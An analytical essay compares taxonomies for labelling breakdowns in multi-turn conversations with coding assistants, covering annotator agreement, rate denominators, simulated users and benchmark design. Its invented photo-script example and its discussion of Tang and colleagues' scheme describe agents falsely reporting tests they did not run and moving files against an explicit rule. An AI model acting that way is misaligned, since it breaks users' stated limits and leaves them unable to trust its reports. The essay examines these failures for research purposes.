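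Agreement shows that annotators apply a definition consistently, but the definition may still not be useful. If a codebook defined a breakdown as any reply longer than 50 lines, two annotators could agree perfectly by counting lines. They would still miss the lost HTML formatting in a short script, and they would label many long replies as breakdowns even though users were happy with them.

Researchers can also raise agreement by narrowing what they measure. O'Brien and colleagues first tried a codebook with 11 categories. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that allows more than two annotators, was 0.52 across four sets of labels for 29 conversations. They then kept only eight misconceptions that were easy to see in a transcript, and agreement among three annotators was 0.62 on 30 new conversations. After the annotators discussed those conversations, corrected two oversights and tightened one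 definition, agreement on the same 30 rose to 0.72.

One of the discarded categories covered users who seemed to expect a chatbot to judge whether a program worked. The researchers couldn't agree on what a question like "does this work?" implied about a user's beliefs, so dropping the category was reasonable. But the study no longer measures this misconception, which may still be common among programmers.

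Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. Two careful readers of "could we paginate?" might disagree about whether the request was ambiguous because one has built many websites with page links and the other many with infinite scroll. A stricter rule could make them choose the same label, but it wouldn't help them work out what the developer meant.

A high agreement score is weak evidence that the categories were well chosen. For the interaction smells, the students reached 0.82 with a scheme of seven types, but the team published a different scheme. A better test would be to have two teams independently sort the same conversations into their own categories, then compare the results. Zhang and colleagues had two groups of experts who could have done this, but the groups discussed their disagreements until they shared a single list.

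## Counting breakdowns: denominators and simulated users

The real conversations behind the nine interaction smells mostly involve models from 2023. To see whether later models had the same problems, Zhang and colleagues gave programming tasks to six: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B. All six are now old, so the test is more useful as an example of how to count breakdowns than as a guide to current assistants.

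The tasks came from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real chatbot users, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 items for judging the answer. GPT-4 simulated the user. After each reply, an automatic scorer compared the code with the checklist and gave it 0 to 10 points. A score of 9 or more ended the task as a success. Otherwise, the scorer produced an error report, which GPT-4 turned into the next user message. If the model hadn't reached 9 points after 11 turns, the task counted as a failure.

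Three subtypes dominated the results:

| Model | Must-do omission | Partial functionality breakdown | Repetitive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.86% | 34.78% | 48.83% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50.00% | 33.52% | 28.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.65% | 8.65% | 56.76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.38% | 55.17% | 39.50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.24% | 44.44% | 34.30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.13% | 37.16% | 32.57% |

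None of the other six subtypes exceeded about 7 percent for any model.

GPT-4o's repetition rate is in doubt. It is 48.83 percent in the paper's table, the second-highest of the six, but 25.42 percent in the text, where it is described as the lowest. Zhang and colleagues use the higher figure again when they test their remedy, which supposedly cut GPT-4o's repetition to 36.79 percent. If 25.42 percent were correct, the remedy would have increased repetition.

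### Recovering the number of turns

The paper doesn't state how many turns these percentages are based on, so the totals below are reconstructed from its table of success rates.

The paper reports 170 tasks per model, but all twelve published success rates are multiples of 1/60. DeepSeek-Chat's 91.67 percent, for example, is 55 tasks out of 60. With 170 tasks, the closest possible rate would be 91.76 percent. The results therefore seem to come from 60 tasks per model.

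If a model solved $s$ of the 60 tasks in an average of $a$ turns, and each failed task ran for all 11 turns, the total number of turns is

$$T = s\,a + 11\,(60 - s).$$

Gemini used about 172 turns on the 42 tasks it solved (4.10 on average) and 198 on the 18 it failed, or about 370 in total. Each of its nine smell rates corresponds to a whole number of turns out of 370. For example, 78.65 percent for must-do omissions is 291 turns, and 8.65 percent for functionality breakdowns is 32. Nine such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the rates are almost certainly shares of all turns.

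| Model | Tasks solved | Turns implied by the success table | Turns that fit the smell rates | Turns in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 294 | 299 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 55 | 182 | 182 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 370 | 370 | 198 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46 | 319 | 319 | 154 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 207 | 207 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55 | 217 | 218 | 55 |

The two methods agree for four models and differ by one turn for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o's totals would also agree if its successful tasks had averaged 3.32 turns, so the published 3.22 may be a typo. The calculation doesn't settle the question about repetition, because 25.42 and 48.83 percent both correspond to whole numbers of turns out of 299.

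### What a rate per turn measures

More than half of Gemini's turns come from failed tasks, compared with only about a tenth of Qwen2.5-72B's. In these turns the model has already failed to satisfy the checklist, often several times, so a rate per turn partly measures how often a model fails tasks. Ranking the six models by the share of their turns that scored below 9 gives the same order as ranking them by must-do omissions.

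A single fault can also count many times. Suppose a program must save its results to a file and the assistant never gets this right. Over 11 turns, the missing feature could add ten must-do omissions to the total, one for each turn after the first. If the assistant left the feature out in turn 2 but included it in turn 3, the fault would count only once.

The published rates suggest that some broken features were counted more than once. Excluding the first turn of each task, Qwen2.5-32B had 259 turns. Of these, 176 were labeled as functionality breakdowns and 126 as repetitive responses, so at least 43 received both labels. But a reply that means the same as the previous one can't break anything that still worked a turn earlier. Presumably the language model that helped with the labeling marked the same damage again each time the assistant repeated the damaged code.

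First turns distort the comparison as well. An assistant can't break an earlier instruction in the first turn, so every first turn lowers the rate. First turns make up a third of DeepSeek-Chat's total but less than a sixth of Gemini's. Leaving them out changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Must-do omissions, all turns | Must-do omissions, without first turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 73.6% |
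| DeepSeek-Chat | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.1% | 74.7% |

DeepSeek-Chat's 9-point lead over GPT-4o disappears, and Gemini still stands out from the other five models, which end up within about 6 points of one another. Comparing the share of tasks with at least one omission would be fairer, because long failures wouldn't count more than short ones, but that share can't be calculated from the published figures.

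The fixed script that Ma and colleagues used avoids the problem because every model's results cover the same eight turns. But it makes the conversations less natural, because the user asks for caching in turn 4 even if the function stopped working in turn 2.

### The same problem in the real conversations

The rates for the 378 real conversations convert to counts in the same way. Each of the nine rates corresponds to a whole number of turns out of 1,275, or 3.4 turns per conversation. That total probably includes turns that received no label, because the team counted only 1,219 user messages in the same sample for its earlier study.

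Of the 1,275 turns, 378 open a conversation and so can't violate anything said earlier. Must-do omissions affect 489 turns, which is 38 percent of the total but about 55 percent of the 897 later turns. Excluding opening turns also raises the share with functionality breakdowns from 29 to 41 percent. Even these higher figures may underestimate how often assistants break applicable instructions, since some later turns had no earlier instruction that applied to them.

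The counts also show that annotators gave a single turn multiple labels more often than the shares' total of 104.63 percent suggests. The seven history-related subtypes account for 1,229 labels, all of which must fall within the 897 later turns, an average of 1.37 per turn.

### Whether understanding requests is still a problem

In the six-model test, ambiguous instructions made up 0.67 to 2.20 percent of turns and incomplete ones 0.31 to 3.30 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding the user's intent is no longer the main bottleneck in multi-turn interactions.

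The test can't support this, because GPT-4 wrote the requests. It worked from a report that listed what was wrong with the code, so its requests were unlikely to be vague. A real user may notice only that a page "looks off", without knowing which part of the code is responsible. The low rates show that GPT-4 can turn an error report into a clear request.

These two labels also describe the user's message, not how well the assistant understood it. The real conversations are somewhat better evidence, because people wrote the requests and only about 8 percent of turns received either label. But Tang and colleagues, whose codebook includes a label for misread intent, found it in 27 percent of misalignment episodes. A proper test of the conclusion would need real users' requests and a separate judgment of whether the assistant understood them.

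### A remedy that works before the code is written

Zhang and colleagues' checklist tool, Invariant-aware Constraint Evolution (InCE), has two parts. One maintains a list of the constraints currently in force, and the other checks each new request against that list. The model that writes the code gets the resulting checklist along with the full conversation. Neither part runs the code afterwards.

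The following table shows how the tool affected task success. The average number of turns is also reconstructed, and it covers all 60 tasks, including those that failed.

| Model | Tasks solved without InCE | Tasks solved with InCE | Turns per task without InCE | Turns per task with InCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 50 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 46 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 55 | 56 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
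| Qwen2.5-32B | 46 | 48 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 56 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55 | 56 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The paper describes GPT-4o's gain of 5 percentage points as substantial, but the gain amounts to three tasks. Language models don't give the same answer every time, so a second run could easily reverse a difference that small. Five of the six models improved, but at least five would improve about 11 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

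GPT-4o averaged 3.54 turns on successful tasks with the tool and 3.22 without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to hard tasks that the model could now finish, and the numbers are consistent with that. If nothing else changed, the three extra successes would have averaged between 8 and 9 turns, still fewer than failing after 11.

The smell rates with InCE are harder to interpret. Gemini solved 46 tasks in an average of 3.80 turns and failed 14, for a total of about 329 turns. One turn would then be 0.30 percent of the total, yet the paper reports 0.27 percent each for incomplete instructions and signature mismatches. That rate matches one turn out of 370, Gemini's total without InCE. Most of the other rates with InCE also fit the totals without it.

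Zhang and colleagues may have divided the new counts by the old numbers of turns. If so, Gemini's must-do omissions stayed at about 79 percent of the turns it actually took, rather than falling from 78.65 to 70.58 percent. Its repetitive responses would still have fallen, from 56.76 to about 49 percent. This is uncertain because a few of the rates, including 70.58 percent, don't correspond to a whole number of turns under either total.

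Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that reminders alone do little. When they repeated all earlier requirements before each request, DeepSeek-V3 passed 80.1 percent of the original tests in turn 8, compared with 75.8 percent without reminders. But the run with reminders also started higher, at 91.2 percent compared with 87.6, before the model had seen any reminder. Over the conversation, the pass rate fell 11.1 points with reminders and 11.8 without. With the verification gate that reruns old tests, it fell only 3.2 points, and adding reminders to the gate did not improve the result further.

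### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

In the six-model test, every user message after the first is a complaint, because the conversation continues only when the checklist score is too low. Real users also write for other reasons. According to Baumann and colleagues, 18.2 percent of users' messages to coding agents ask for help understanding existing code, and another 12.6 percent concern routine work with the project's version history. Real users can also accept an imperfect result or give up after three turns, which GPT-4 couldn't do as the simulated user.

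The largest direct comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable ones. The simulated customers gave more details up front and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users sent about twice as many polite messages as people and asked about twice as many questions.

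Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, but newer studies have found related problems there. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared six simulators by replaying 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps and games with an agent. One simulator, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as the real users did. In one session, a real user who wanted an overlay for a video game complained that the colors were "just like not updating". In the replay, the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix and in which file.

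A user who finds the bug for the agent makes the agent look more capable than it is. GPT-4, as the simulated user in the six-model test, may have given this kind of help, since it was given the scorer's error report. How much this helped depends on how precisely the reports described the faults.

Simulated users also get the timing of requests wrong. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested several simulators on 89 recorded coding sessions. One had a list of what the user wanted but no guidance on how to behave, and in 77.5 percent of its replays it asked for at least one thing before the real user had. Kim and colleagues' own simulator tracks what led the user to make each request, such as a failing test, and waits for that to happen. Its replies were the most similar to the real ones, but scored only 53.2 out of 100. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives its simulated user a persona modeled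 on the short, casual messages in Baumann and colleagues' collection, and the version that Kim and colleagues tested scored 35.0.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Its simulated developers' follow-ups contained everything the real developer had asked for in 59.65 percent of 171 cases, and at least one of the same requirements in another 29.82 percent. However, the comparison allowed the simulator to combine several turns into one, so a simulated developer who asked for everything at once could count as a perfect match, even though that would have made the agent's job easier.

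The accuracy of breakdown counts from simulated users depends most on whether they object when real users would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back in 20.5 percent of cases after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back in 27.1 percent of cases after either one. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, which made much less difference to real users. Three other simulators came close to the real users' pattern, so not all language models have this fault. But a simulated user that objects only to errors, as GPT-4 did in the six-model test, leaves out many of the reasons people object.

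### Convincing users and useful measurements

A simulated user can seem real and still respond poorly to the agent. In a test reported in *SWE-Together*, four people compared recordings of real and simulated users and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user in 46 percent of 312 judgments, which is close to guessing. Yet Kim and colleagues found at least one passive reply in 96.1 percent of their replays with the same kind of simulator. When the new agent did something the original one hadn't, the simulated user often had no suitable message and accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

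To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one instructed to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other instructed to repeat them. They scored each replay by how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the user needed. With a good simulated user, the first agent should score higher. It won 66.3 percent of comparisons with Kim and colleagues' simulator. With the three alternatives, it won between 50.6 and 55.6 percent, which isn't reliably better than chance, so a test using one of them could miss the improvement it was meant to detect.

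The usual quality checks for simulators don't catch all such problems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulated user in ten ways, such as by telling it to approve broken work or to favor one agent. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for the users who approved broken work than for the undamaged ones. In the six-model test, the scorer decided when a task was finished, so GPT-4 couldn't accept bad code. That is an advantage, but any mistakes in the checklist or the scoring affect every conversation.

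A simulator that behaves like real users can still rank agents unreliably. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also used each of the six simulators to rank nine agents, and compared these rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did. The simulator whose overall behavior was closest to that of real users matched their order on only about 26.

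There may also be no single correct ranking of models. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 tasks with five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which model came first depended on how the users worked, such as whether they gave the details at the start or made requests only as things came up. GPT-4's tendency to turn error reports into corrections is only one way of working.

No published test appears to have applied the nine interaction smells to models newer than the original six. The nearest substitute is *SWE-Together*, which counts how often the simulated user has to correct the agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint that something may be wrong counts as 0.2. Of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 needed the least correction, averaging 1.38 per task, and MiniMax-2.7 needed the most, averaging 2.17.

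These averages are per task, so a long conversation doesn't enlarge the denominator. Like the omission rates, though, they overlap heavily with task success. Models that solved more tasks generally received fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models. The count also doesn't distinguish an agent that forgot an instruction from one that broke a working feature, so it can't replace the nine subtypes for someone who wants to know what to fix.

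## Choosing the categories: what each design gains and loses

The best set of categories depends on what the labels are for. Zhang and colleagues divide poor requests into ambiguous and incomplete ones. This distinction is useful to an interface designer, because an assistant could offer the four streaming protocols as buttons but would need an empty form to ask for the columns of a database table. A team training a detector, a program that flags breakdowns automatically, might prefer to merge the two categories, because the 1,275 labeled turns contain only about 49 ambiguous requests and 56 incomplete ones. A team diagnosing a model might drop both, since they describe the user's message and not the model's work.

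### Starting from theory or from data

Researchers can derive categories from a theory of how conversation should work or from examples of conversations that went wrong. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues tried both on Japanese chat systems built for small talk, then combined the results. They compare all three sets of categories in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (2021).

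The theory-based version starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which say that cooperative speakers give the right amount of information, tell the truth, stay relevant and speak clearly. The researchers combined these maxims with four scopes: the single utterance, the reply to the previous message, the conversation so far and the world outside it. They then removed impossible combinations and added some errors specific to machines, which gave them 16 types. Categories derived from a theory can cover errors that nobody has observed yet. But Grice was describing people who cooperate, and his maxims are hard to apply to a system that answers "What do you eat?" with "I like sports". An annotator could call that answer irrelevant, a failure to understand or a remark with no clear intention.

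For the data-based version, researchers wrote more than 1,500 comments on errors they had seen, and a clustering algorithm sorted the comments into 17 groups. These groups fit the systems of the time better but might not fit later ones.

The combined version keeps the four scopes but replaces Grice's maxims with a simpler distinction between form and content. Replying "I like sports" to a question about food is an error of form, because the question calls for an answer about food, and it is labeled "ignore question". If a user asks whether the system has favorite sweets and it says only "Yes", the form is right but the expected content is missing, so the label is "ignore expectation". The combined version has 17 types in all.

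Two experts and ten crowd workers labeled the same 599 faulty utterances with each version. Their agreement, measured with a form of Fleiss' kappa adapted to multiple labels, was as follows:

| Version | Types used | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From theory | 16 | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| From data | 13, after the researchers removed or merged some | 0.362 | 0.427 |
| Combined | 17 | 0.567 | 0.488 |

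The comparison is somewhat biased toward the combined version, because the researchers designed it using other dialogues with the same systems. Even so, the theory-based version did so badly that it is hard to recommend theory-based categories without checking them against real examples.

The layout still came from theory. A grid of scopes shows where a type might be missing, which a plain list does not. The three categories of interaction smells came from a card sort but have a similar layout, which makes it easy to see that a comparison with the current request is missing.

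### Categories chosen as tests

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, took a different approach. They chose four abilities that leading models seemed to lack and built conversations to test them:

- Instruction retention means following an instruction that the user gave in the first turn and said would apply throughout.
- Inference memory means using a fact the user mentioned earlier when a later request depends on it. For example, a user says that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes for her.
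- Reliable versioned editing means revising a text, plan or program over several turns, including going back to an earlier version.
- Self-coherence means staying consistent with earlier replies instead of agreeing when the user contradicts them.

A language model wrote the user's messages, which were meant to provoke a failure, and people then edited the conversations. They kept only the 273 conversations that at least three of six leading models failed. Models are graded only on their reply to the last message.

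Tests like these are easier to score than real transcripts. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Given this question, an LLM judge agreed with human raters about 94 percent of the time. Given only the whole conversation, it agreed less than 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Since the models failed most of the tests, the judge must have approved more than half of the bad replies.

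But tests chosen in this way can't show how common a problem is. MultiChallenge has 113 conversations on inference memory and 41 on versioned editing because its creators included that many, so the counts don't show that users run into the first problem almost three times as often. The selection method also partly explains the low scores in the original paper. If at least three of the six models fail each conversation, the average score across all six can't exceed 50 percent.

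The choice of categories can change which model ranks first. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of 41.4 percent across the four categories, ahead of o1-preview with 37.2 percent. If the test had included only inference memory and versioned editing, o1-preview would have come first with 40.3 percent, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30.8 percent.

Current models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT 6.1 Sol is first with 81.95 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70 and Muse Spark with 75.52. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because Scale Labs has since revised the conversations and the scoring. When it first reran the revised test, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 65.67 percent. At that point, Scale Labs found that models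 had improved most on inference memory and instruction retention, while self-coherence and versioned editing remained difficult. A team diagnosing a model needs to know about that difference, and a single overall score would have hidden it.

### Few or many types, separate or overlapping

Narrow types are more informative, but annotators confuse them more easily. In one of Higashinaka and colleagues' dialogues, a user says it is scary to get used to death. The system asks whether the user fell off a Tetrapod (a concrete block used in sea walls), and the user says no. The system then says that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators called this a sudden change of topic. Others saw some connection to what came before and chose "unclear intention". Merging the two types would end the disagreement, but it would hide the difference between a system that loses the topic and one that stays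 on it without making sense.

Narrow types also have few examples each. Code rollback, at 1.10 percent, amounts to 14 turns in Zhang and colleagues' sample, which is too few to train a detector or test one properly. A hierarchy is a reasonable compromise, because a team can train the detector on the broad category of historical response violation and have people assign subtypes to the turns it flags.

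Exclusive labels, where each case gets exactly one, are easier to count and to predict, and the shares add up to 100 percent. But many breakdowns involve two failures. Tang and colleagues asked for a single symptom where possible and allowed more only when leaving one out would clearly distort the picture. Even so, 27.56 percent of the episodes with an inaccurate self-report also had a constraint violation. That is about 6 percent of all episodes. If annotators had been forced to choose, the result would have depended on which label took priority:

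| Rule for episodes with both labels | Constraint violations | Inaccurate self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both labels | 38.3% | 22.6% |
| Keep only the constraint violation | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| Keep only the inaccurate self-report | 32.1% | 22.6% |

The combination is also useful to know about in itself. In these episodes, the agent typically reported that it had met a condition when it hadn't. An interface designer who knew only that agents break rules might add a checklist for the agent, which would do little good if the agent ticks boxes for things it hasn't done.

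Overlapping labels make detectors harder to evaluate. *ChatChecker* asks GPT-4o to find breakdowns and list every error type that fits. On 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, the model's list exactly matched the human labels only 18.8 percent of the time, partly because the human annotators could not combine certain types with others. They averaged 1.12 types per breakdown, compared with 1.68 for the model. The model's list included all the human labels in 45.8 percent of cases, but in almost half the cases the two had no type in common.

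The list of types still helped the model find breakdowns. With the *ChatChecker* prompt, GPT-4o found 81.8 percent of English breakdowns, up from 73.2 percent with Ghassel and colleagues' shorter prompt, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 73.6 to 71.6 percent. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the list may not account for all of the improvement. But a set of categories can apparently help a model detect breakdowns by indicating what to look for, even if the model is bad at telling the categories apart.

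### A place for cases that don't fit

Without a catch-all category, annotators have to force an unfamiliar failure into the nearest type or leave it unlabeled. An "other" category lets them set the failure aside for someone to examine later, but they may also use it for cases that are merely difficult. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a description of three to eight words with each use of "other". The descriptions also give researchers a basis for defining new categories.

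However, their rule doesn't let annotators combine "other" with any named symptom. If an agent breaks a stated rule and also fails in an entirely new way, the annotator can record only one of the two failures. New failures that usually accompany familiar ones could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Allowing "other" as an additional label would fix this.

A catch-all category is of little use for training a detector, because the cases in it have nothing in common. It is most useful to researchers who are still developing their categories. The list of interaction smells has no such category.

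### General labels or labels for programming

Unlike "signature mismatch," which applies only to programming, "self-contradiction" applies to any conversation, so researchers can use it to compare a coding assistant with a travel agent's chatbot. However, programmers can't tell from such a general label what to check. A compiler can catch many signature mismatches, but not an assistant that recommends a library in one turn and warns against it in the next.

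*ChatChecker* keeps the general types for small talk and adds nine for systems that carry out tasks. Three concern task success: failing to perform the task, update information or clarify. Three concern efficiency: redundancy, lack of brevity and lack of clarity. The last three concern requests outside the system's field, which it may fail to recognize, communicate or resolve.

One test conversation shows why categories designed for small talk aren't enough. A simulated user asked a tourist assistant for a table for two at The Pint Shop on Friday at 7:00 PM. The assistant then asked whether the user wanted a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi. When the user repeated the details, it replied that the restaurant wasn't in its database, although it had recommended the place earlier. "Self-contradiction" fits that last reply but leaves out the lack of a reservation, which matters most to the user.

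Nobody has checked the nine added types against human labels, because the human annotators in the error-type test used only the categories for small talk. A reservation is also much simpler than a program. A coding assistant can complete the latest task while breaking an earlier one, and none of the nine types describes that failure precisely.

### One conversation, four schemes

An invented conversation with a coding agent shows how much the choice of scheme matters. A user asks for a script that copies holiday photos and names each copy by the date the photo was taken. The user adds that the agent must not move or change the originals at any point in the project, and mentions that the script is for their father, who uses Windows. The agent writes the script and reports that it has tested the script on every photo.

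In turn 2, the user complains that the script crashes on all the PNG files (a common image format) and so can't have been tested on every photo. The agent explains that PNG files store the date in a different place and fixes the crash. But the first version numbered photos taken in the same second, and the user doesn't notice that the new version overwrites one copy with the other.

In turn 3, the user asks why the script is so slow. The agent rewrites the script to process several photos at once instead of answering. In turn 4, the user objects that this was only a question, then asks for a folder for each year. The agent creates the folders and moves the originals into them.

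In turn 5, the user tells the agent to put the originals back, which it does. The user also asks, "PNG files can't store a date, right?" The agent agrees that they can't. In turn 6, the user points out that the agent had said the opposite and asks for a short guide that their father can follow. The agent writes one for a Mac, and the conversation ends.

The labels below follow the written definitions of each scheme. For Tang and colleagues' scheme, the cause is in parentheses.

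| Turn | Failure | Interaction smells | Tang and colleagues | Higashinaka and colleagues | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Script crashes despite the claim of full testing | None | Inaccurate self-reporting; faulty implementation (cannot determine) | None | None |
| 2 | Copies overwrite each other | Partial functionality breakdown | None | None | None |
| 3 | Agent rewrites the script instead of answering | None | Self-initiated overreach; misread developer intent (scope overreach) | Ignore question | None |
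| 4 | Agent moves the originals | Must-not violation | Developer constraint violation (instruction-following failure) | None | Instruction retention |
| 5 | Agent contradicts its earlier statement about PNG files | Cross-turn inconsistency | Wrong project diagnosis (context loss) | Self-contradiction | Self-coherence |
| 6 | Guide is for the wrong kind of computer | None | None | None | Inference memory |

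Only the contradiction in turn 5 has a label in all four schemes. Moving the originals was a more serious failure, but an annotator of small talk would find nothing odd about a polite message saying that the photos are now sorted by year.

The blanks have different causes. The false claim in turn 1 isn't an interaction smell because there was no earlier turn for it to conflict with. Tang and colleagues' column leaves out the overwritten copies because the user never complained about them. It also leaves out the wrong guide because the conversation ended before the user could complain. If the user had sent one more message complaining about the guide, the column would have had five entries instead of four.

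Some cells depend on how broadly an annotator reads a definition. The detail about the father's computer is a fact, not an instruction, so the wrong guide isn't strictly a must-do omission. But Zhang and colleagues counted an implicit requirement in their house-price example, and the wrong guide would be a must-do omission on that reading. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' general description of versioned editing could cover the lost numbering in turn 2, although their example concerns a user who refers back to an earlier version.

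The schemes would also lead a team to different conclusions about the agent's main problem. Two of the three interaction smells concern damage to the agent's own earlier output, which suggests rerunning old tests and checking new statements against previous ones. Two of the three MultiChallenge labels concern things the user said in turn 1, which suggests improving the agent's memory of the user's messages. Tang and colleagues' labels describe an agent that does more than it was asked and reports tests it may not have run, so the team might require confirmation before edits and proof of testing. Four of the six turns look fine under Higashinaka and colleagues' labels.

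None of these diagnoses is wrong, but a team that used only one scheme would probably fix only part of the problem. When the assistant is unfamiliar, it makes sense to label a small sample with two very different schemes before choosing one for the full collection.

### Criteria for a good taxonomy

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*, say a taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They call a taxonomy robust if its categories separate the cases well enough to be interesting. The three-part scheme of interaction smells meets some of these criteria better than others.

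The taxonomy is concise, since an annotator can remember its nine subtypes. It is less robust because 38 percent of turns are labeled must-do omission, which covers problems as different as a missing file format, a skipped data-cleaning step and an ignored request for comments. It isn't comprehensive, as turns 1 and 3 of the photo conversation show. The labels help explain a breakdown by showing what the reply conflicts with, which helps a reader find the relevant earlier message, but they rarely show why the conflict arose.

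The scheme does best on extendibility. Two of its categories are based on comparing the reply with something else, so researchers can add other comparisons. Comparing the reply with the current request would cover the unanswered question in turn 3, and comparing it with the project's files and command log would cover the false claim about testing in turn 1. Neither addition would change the nine existing labels.

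Nickerson and colleagues also want the options within each dimension of a taxonomy to be mutually exclusive. The nine subtypes are not, since the email that lost its HTML formatting fit more than one. Treating each subtype as its own yes-or-no question would solve the problem.

In *Taxonomies in Software Engineering*, Usman and colleagues (2017) recommend validating a taxonomy by showing that its categories are distinct, comparing it with existing schemes or demonstrating that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues discuss many benchmarks but don't compare their own categories with earlier types of dialogue error. Two of the nine smells closely resemble Higashinaka and colleagues' "self-contradiction" and "repetition".

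Their best evidence of usefulness is a set of three design guidelines, each aimed at particular smells:

| Guideline | Smells it targets |
|---|---|
| Keep a separate list of the user's lasting requirements | Must-do omission, must-not violation |
| Limit which code the assistant may change in each turn | Partial functionality breakdown, code rollback |
| Check each request before generating code | Ambiguous instruction, incomplete instruction, cross-turn inconsistency |

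The guidelines group the smells differently from the published categories. They put cross-turn inconsistency with the two kinds of poor request, and no guideline is specific to signature mismatch or repetitive response. An interface designer would probably find it more practical to group the smells by remedy than by what the reply conflicts with.

### When the assistants change

Researchers who study agents can either keep the categories drawn from older chat assistants, so that results remain comparable, or revise them to fit agents.

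Higashinaka and colleagues' results suggest that a good list of error types can remain useful for newer systems than the ones it was based on. They applied their 17 types to three older chat systems and two newer ones based on neural networks. Ignored questions made up between 18 and 24 percent of the errors in the older systems, but 1.4 and 3.6 percent in the newer ones. Self-contradictions rose from at most 2.3 percent to 27.2 and 12.0 percent. The newer figures come from only ten dialogues per system, but the changes are large.

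The rise of self-contradiction is also a reason not to remove rare categories too quickly. It made up just 0.4 percent of errors in one of the older systems, and a team simplifying its codebook might have merged it with another category. Tang and colleagues took the same risk when they merged contradictory instructions with underspecified ones. Developers now give agents instructions in several places, including chat messages and project files, so contradictions may become more common, and researchers using the merged category couldn't detect the increase.

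The interaction smells have a more basic problem when applied to agents, because they depend on how the work is divided into turns. Suppose a user tells an agent in a single message to reorganize a project and leave the database alone. The agent follows the rule for the first fifty commands and then deletes a table. In a chat, the same work might have taken ten turns, and the deletion would have counted as a must-not violation. Here it doesn't count as a smell, because the instruction is in the current message. As agents do more work per turn, the number of smells could fall even if agents forget instructions just as often.

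"Earlier response" also means something different for agents. In a chat, the assistant's previous code is in the transcript, but an agent's code is in files that the user or another agent may have edited since. A function call that conflicts with the definition written in turn 3 may therefore match the edited definition by turn 6. If an agent writes a call with the wrong inputs, sees the compiler's error and corrects it before replying, an annotator will find the signature mismatch only by reading the log, even though its only effect on the user was a delay.

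A team can revise its categories and still compare some results with earlier ones. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which adapts the test to spoken conversation, keeps three of the four original categories and replaces versioned editing with "voice editing", which covers users who correct themselves mid-sentence. For coding agents, researchers could keep the nine smells, add the two missing comparisons and record which command in a turn broke a rule. They would also need to label some of the old chats with the new list, because otherwise a rise in false reports or unrequested changes might only mean that nobody had counted them before.
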